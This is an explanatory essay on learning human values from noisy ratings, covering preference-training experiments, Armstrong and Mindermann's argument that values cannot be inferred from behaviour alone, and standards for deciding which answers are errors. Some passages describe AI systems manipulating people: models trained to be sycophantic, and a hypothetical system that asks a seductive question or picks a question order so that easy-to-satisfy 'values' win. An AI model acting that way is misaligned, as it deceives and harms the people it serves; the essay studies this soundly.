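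Huang and colleagues trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on two sets of human comparisons using three training methods. They measured how often the trained models' replies beat those of older GPT-4 models on two standard benchmarks. The scores rose in 32 of 36 cases, with 15 of the increases statistically significant, and fell slightly in the other four. The table shows results for Llama trained with DPO on the MultiPref dataset. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for reply length.

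| Training data | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary combined votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Without answers that raters were unsure of | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weighting by agreement only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimation only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full method | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from estimating reliability, which raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% and so removed about a fifth of the training comparisons. Dropping every close vote might have worked as well, but the researchers did not test this. Removing the answers that raters were unsure of helped less, but those were only 4% of answers.

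Results from the other dataset, HelpSteer2, are harder to interpret. It does not identify the raters, so the researchers treated each position in the list of answers as if it were one person. Some of the largest gains came with SimPO, a training method that on its own had made the models worse. On AlpacaEval 2, before adjusting for length, Llama won 31.6% of the time without any of this training, 12.3% after ordinary SimPO and 25.6% after SimPO with the new method.

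In these experiments, selecting and weighting ratings changed a small model's benchmark scores. The raters did not judge the results, so the experiments don't show whether the model came closer to what people value.

Kirk and colleagues had people judge the trained models. The models trained on PRISM ratings wrote longer replies than the others, and an AI grader scored them as more sycophantic, meaning too flattering and agreeable. Participants preferred both traits. Each additional 100 characters in a first reply raised the odds of choosing it by 57%. Estimating the reliability of ratings would not remove a bias like this, because raters who share it agree with each other.

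## What must be assumed before an answer counts as an error

Anyone who discounts an unreliable rater, or treats two answers out of ten as slips, has already decided what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that nobody can base this decision on data alone. Even if a researcher knew what a person would do in every possible situation, including how they would answer every question, the researcher could not work out what the person values without assuming something about how well the person acts on those values.

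### One record, three sets of values

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner p is the rule that turns those values into behaviour, with all the person's skills, biases and lapses. The behaviour π is the result of applying the planner to the values:

p(R) = π

A person's behaviour π does not by itself rule out any values R, because any values can be combined with a planner that ignores them and always produces π. Trying to find R from π alone is like trying to find the first of two numbers knowing only that they multiply to 12. An AI system that tried to serve the person without further assumptions could therefore go badly wrong. Whatever it does, under some values that fit the behaviour it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

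The volunteer who gives the kidney to patient A eight times out of ten could be any of these people:

| What the volunteer values | How the volunteer acts on it |
|---|---|
| Giving the kidney to A | Chooses against this 20% of the time |
| Giving the kidney to B | Chooses against this 80% of the time |
| Answering A about eight times in ten and B otherwise | Never makes an error |

Asking about other patients does not help. In the logit model, a preference for A with some errors means a gap of 1.39 and an error size of 1. If both numbers are negative instead, the formula gives

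P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(−1.39)/(−1))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.39)) = 0.8

A negative error size describes someone who tends to pick the option they value less. If the volunteer's values are reversed as well, the two minus signs cancel for every pair of patients, and the volunteer always behaves like one who prefers A. The volunteer would also say "I prefer A", because speaking is behaviour too. Response times cannot reveal the reversal either, because the method that uses them assumes that people pick whichever option seems better at that moment. The preference for mixed answers can also fit any data, if we suppose that the volunteer values giving exactly the observed mix for each pair.

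Opposite values can lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. He is unlikely to beat her hand, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Someone who could see how she reached her decision might be able to tell which explanation is right. But to read this from her brain, researchers would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

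### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When two theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program for a planner and its values becomes a program for the behaviour if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the values. So no combination of planner and values can be much simpler than the behaviour.

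But some absurd combinations are almost as simple as the behaviour. In one, the person values nothing and follows π by rote. In another, the person values only doing whatever π prescribes, and does it perfectly. Each can be written as the program for π plus a few lines, so both are among the simplest explanations. Reversing both the values and the planner also adds very little to a program's length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposite. These results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. We could design a language with a one-letter command for the sensible explanation, but only if we already knew what that explanation was.

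Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to include how biased the person is in each situation, such as why an anchor seems to shift the price of chocolate more than the price of wine. The absurd explanations leave this out. But if people's brains really do pursue values imperfectly, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain both the values and the imperfections. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, and the conjecture would be false, although the sign-reversed values would still be about as simple as the real ones.

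Reviewers for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that published the paper, had similar doubts. One complained that the paper contained no human data. Another thought the first proof added little to an earlier result and considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution. The second reviewer at first found a key assumption about complexity unjustified, but accepted it after the authors replied.

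Physicists also face rival theories that no data can separate. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by Armstrong, gives the example of invisible angels who push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations predict. Physicists don't need to refute the angels, because every prediction is the same with or without them. But it matters a great deal which values we attribute to the volunteer, because a hospital that thinks the volunteer prefers B will give the kidney to B.

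### Ruling out the absurd explanations

We can rule out the reversed preference by assuming that people choose what they prefer more often than not. Logit and probit models make this assumption by requiring the error size to be positive. It is a weak assumption if it only has to hold across most questions, but it can still fail for a particular pair, as when a volunteer always overlooks B's waiting time. To detect that, we must also assume that the volunteer weighs the features the same way in other pairs.

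We can rule out the preference for mixed answers by assuming that volunteers care about what happens to the patients and not about the pattern of their own answers. Volunteers may also want each patient to have a chance. Researchers can check for this with urns like those in Zurich, but the test still works only if volunteers choose what they prefer, because someone who chooses against their own wishes would pick the wrong urn too.

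Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as valuing something or acting on it well, which observation alone cannot establish. The two assumptions justify treating the volunteer's answers as evidence about the patients. We need further assumptions when the answers change with time or wording.

### The earlier answer, the later one or neither

Keswani and colleagues found that people's kidney decisions often change within days. They ask whether an AI system should then follow the earlier preference, the later one, neither, or some combination. They want the system to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or distraction, although both kinds of change may look the same in people's choices.

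Existing training methods make assumptions about whether a changed answer is an error. Some give more weight to a person's latest choices, and others treat changed answers as noise and try to limit their effect. Keswani and colleagues suggest two policies for volunteers who keep weighing many features and contradicting themselves. If the volunteers' preferences are still forming, researchers should keep asking and follow the later answers. If the volunteers deliberate this way because the stakes are high, the system could follow their current preferences and show them the inconsistencies.

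Suppose a volunteer picks A over B in the first seven sessions and B over A in the last three. In every session, the volunteer also picks B over C and C over A. When the researcher lists each patient's life expectancy with and without the kidney, instead of the years gained, the volunteer always picks B. If the researcher laid out all these answers, the volunteer would say that A and B have equal claims and ask for a coin toss. Five common standards lead to different conclusions:

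| Standard | Who should get the kidney |
|---|---|
| Stability over time | A, the most frequent answer to the original question |
| Agreement across wordings | No verdict, since the usual answer depends on the wording |
| Conformity to axioms | Probably B, since choosing A over B completes a cycle |
| Endorsement after reflection | Whoever wins a coin toss |
| Latest answer | B |

If we treat the volunteer's most frequent answer as the correct one, one bad day can't change it, and the volunteer will probably still agree with it next week. But a volunteer who has changed their mind for good would have to pick B at least five more times before the count favoured B. This standard also treats a mistake as correct if the volunteer repeats it often enough, and it requires us to decide which occasions are alike. Armstrong remarks in *Normative assumptions* that he prefers cereal to curry most mornings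 and curry to cereal at lunch, and nobody considers this irrational. We call a change in someone's answer an error only if we think that whatever differed between the two occasions shouldn't matter.

If two wordings state the same facts, different answers cannot reflect any difference between the patients, which is a good reason to distrust answers that depend on the wording. But researchers have to decide which differences between questions are irrelevant, and they rely on their own sense of what people care about. Armstrong compares three situations in which something other than the product changes what people will pay for it: they have just heard a random number, the seller has insulted or complimented them, or the seller has done so in an exchange that will be broadcast to the world. The change in price could be the same in all three, but he considers the effect of the number a bias,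 the effect of the broadcast perfectly rational, and the effect of the private insult somewhere in between.

Axioms are attractive because contradictory answers cannot all guide a decision. Inconsistent preferences can also cost a person money through repeated swaps, as in the scheme that Lichtenstein and Slovic's experimenter described. A reader commenting on *Normative assumptions* points out that this alone doesn't prove irrationality, since someone might enjoy the swaps and pay for them as entertainment. We dismiss this possibility because we assume that people don't care about such things. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that expected utility theory sets the norm for rational choice, and argues that some values may have no common measure. If so, a volunteer may be unable to rank some pairs of patients, even if they aren't confused about any of them.

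Axioms also don't settle which answer in a cycle to withdraw, so the verdict for B in the example is only probable. Reversing every answer in a consistent ranking produces another consistent ranking, so axioms can't rule out that people prefer the opposite of what they choose.

On reflection, people can decide for themselves which answers to withdraw, and in the revision experiments many did withdraw some. Regret provides similar evidence. Someone who says "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it" is blaming their own choice rather than bad luck, so we can infer both what they wanted and that they failed to act on it. But a judgment made on reflection is also an answer. If we doubt what people say about their values, we should also doubt what they say about their biases. Their judgment may also depend on which argument they heard last or how much time they had. Armstrong observes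 that people will probably be sober when they decide whether their drunken behaviour reveals their true values.

Following the latest answer respects people's right to change their minds, and it needs no theory of what a good reason is. It works best when people have learned something between answers. But it gives whoever asks last great power, and the result depends on when the researcher stops asking. In the example, stopping after the seventh session would have favoured A.

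### What someone would say if asked

In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong argues that there is often no true value for these standards to find. He discusses the Cold War survey in which support for admitting communist reporters doubled when people were first asked about letting American reporters into the Soviet Union. Support for letting the American reporters in was 90% when that question came first and 66% when it came second. Some people presumably had firm views about press freedom or national security, but Armstrong thinks that most had weak versions of both, and the first question made one of them more prominent. If so, it is a mistake to ask for their "real" opinion, as it may be when a politician changes many voters' minds with one announcement. He expects people to be least settled on issues they have thought about least, including political issues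 that do not exist yet.

Armstrong has proposed collecting a larger set of judgments before deciding how to resolve such conflicts. People have only a few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone explaining an idea to a friend isn't thinking about politics or music, but a brief question would bring up opinions on either. The larger set would include these one-step hypotheticals, which are judgments a person would make if something briefly drew their attention to an issue they aren't considering. The prompt could be a friend's question, an email or something on television, and the person doesn't have to answer aloud. Each prompt leads the person to imagine a situation in a particular way and judge some version of it better than another. In the kidney case, one prompt might make the volunteer picture a patient's children, and another the years spent on a waiting list.

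Armstrong would consider every short prompt that a person could receive within a period such as a week, treating each as if it were the first that week. This limits how much the questions themselves can change the person. Prompts may also raise new issues, such as what rights Neanderthals should have if a tribe of them turned up today. Nobody could ask one person so many questions without changing them, so an AI system would have to estimate most of the answers. Armstrong expects these answers to contradict each other even more than answers to ordinary questions do, but not at random.

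The estimated judgments still have to be combined, and *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes Armstrong's later plan for doing so. The system would link each preference to how the person was picturing the situation, and sort preferences by how general they are. It would apply preferences about other preferences first and let them influence how it combines the rest. For example, a volunteer's wish not to be swayed by the order of a list would come before any choice between A and B.

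The plan still depends on normative assumptions. Somebody has to decide how short a prompt must be, and favouring first reactions conflicts with the standard of reflection. Armstrong accepts this. He holds that there will be several safe ways to settle underdefined values and that choosing among them is a value judgment.

### Treating the question as part of the value

Underdefined values are also a danger if an AI system learns from answers that it can influence. Armstrong imagines a system that is unsure whether people want cake or death. They say "cake" when asked plainly, but "death" when asked a sufficiently seductive question. If the system assumes that people are rational, it can't fit both answers with a simple preference between cake and death. But it can fit them perfectly by concluding that people value cake in a world where someone has asked the plain question, and death in a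 world where someone has asked the seductive one. If death is easier to provide, the system may then ask the seductive question and start killing people.

Armstrong argues that we can't prevent this by telling the system that its questions are its own actions and not part of what people value. Once asked, a question is a vibration in the air, and so part of the world like anything else, and a learner can include it in people's values. The system would have to recognise that the seductive question leads people into error, which requires a normative assumption.

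The same problem can arise in an ordinary logit model. Suppose a volunteer picks A 80% of the time when the researcher lists years of life first, and 40% of the time when waiting time comes first. In the model, these shares correspond to utility differences of 1.39 and −0.41 between A and the alternative. An analyst can fit both exactly by adding a term for the order, but the fit doesn't show what the term means.

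| How the analyst interprets the effect of order | Gap between A and B | Patient favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Listing waiting time first causes a bias | 1.39 | A |
| Both orders cause equal and opposite biases | 0.49 | A, slightly |
| Listing years of life first causes a bias | −0.41 | B |
| Order is part of what the volunteer values | 1.39 or −0.41 | Depends on the list |

All four models predict the same answers, so testing them on new answers would not distinguish them. The last one is the overfitted model that Armstrong warns about. A system that used it could choose the order that led to the easier transplant and count the volunteer as satisfied. Almost everyone would reject this model, but that doesn't show which of the other three to use.

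Armstrong and Mindermann apply their framework to manipulation too. They say an AI system overrides a person's values when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour serves those values badly. A system unsure of the person's values might expect to gain by doing this, for example by making people act on values that are slightly plausible and very easy to satisfy.

### Whether every comparison means something

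A person can answer a question even if the comparison makes no sense. In *A short dialogue on comparability of values*, one speaker claims that we can always find out whether somebody values a candlelit dinner more than a walk on the beach by asking them to choose, and that if they can't, they must value the two about equally. The other speaker asks whether a mile is heavier than an hour. Nobody can choose, but it would be absurd to conclude that the two weigh about the same. When the first speaker objects that values also show in actions, the other imagines a room with two buttons, labelled "one mile is heavier than one hour" and "vice versa". People could press one, but we would learn nothing about weight from which one they pressed.

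If this objection applies to values, some inconsistent answers are not errors, because the person has no underlying preference to report incorrectly. For example, a volunteer who must choose between saving one patient and preserving a rare species may press a button without having a preference between them. Collecting more answers would then give a more precise estimate only of how the volunteer tends to respond when forced to choose.

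A reader replies in the comments that the buttons differ in their consequences. A person who chooses the dinner gets a dinner, which they may or may not want, while nothing that matters to them depends on which label they press. This reply works well for dinners and for lotteries that pay out. It is weaker for survey questions about imaginary patients, because those answers have no consequences either.

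For such questions, researchers can check whether the answers change sensibly when the options do. If a volunteer switches from A to B as B's waiting time grows, and switches back as A gains more years of life, the comparison seems to have some content. This does not prove that an exact balance point exists. Consistency alone is even weaker evidence, since somebody could say every day that a mile is heavier, perhaps because they picture a long road.

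### Assumptions that most people share

Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and that these judgments often agree. The impossibility proof applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be enough to learn people's values. They mention a method that starts from the assumption that people choose well apart from random error, then adapts to their systematic errors.

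For many questions, very weak assumptions seem to be enough. On the uncontroversial kidney pairs, volunteers gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. If we assume that they care about the patients and choose what they prefer more often than not, we can conclude that they favour the usual choice. The stable answer and the latest answer would nearly always favour the same patient, and we would expect the answer after reflection to do so too. These standards give different results mainly on close or unfamiliar questions, and where everyone makes the same mistake.

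Shared assumptions also rule out many explanations that fit the data. A reader commenting on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines an AI system that sees someone drink coffee every morning and never take heroin. The system might infer that the person would rather not need the coffee. It might also infer that the person really wants heroin and is mistaken to avoid it, since they would enjoy it and seek more after trying it. Nearly everybody would reject the heroin conclusion, but the person's friends might disagree about the coffee.

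Agreement between people also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Armstrong adds that people judge one another well in typical situations because they have similar minds, and he expects their judgments to become less reliable in stranger ones. An AI system that allocates kidneys by familiar criteria can therefore rely on shared assumptions more safely than one whose actions would put people in situations nobody has experienced.
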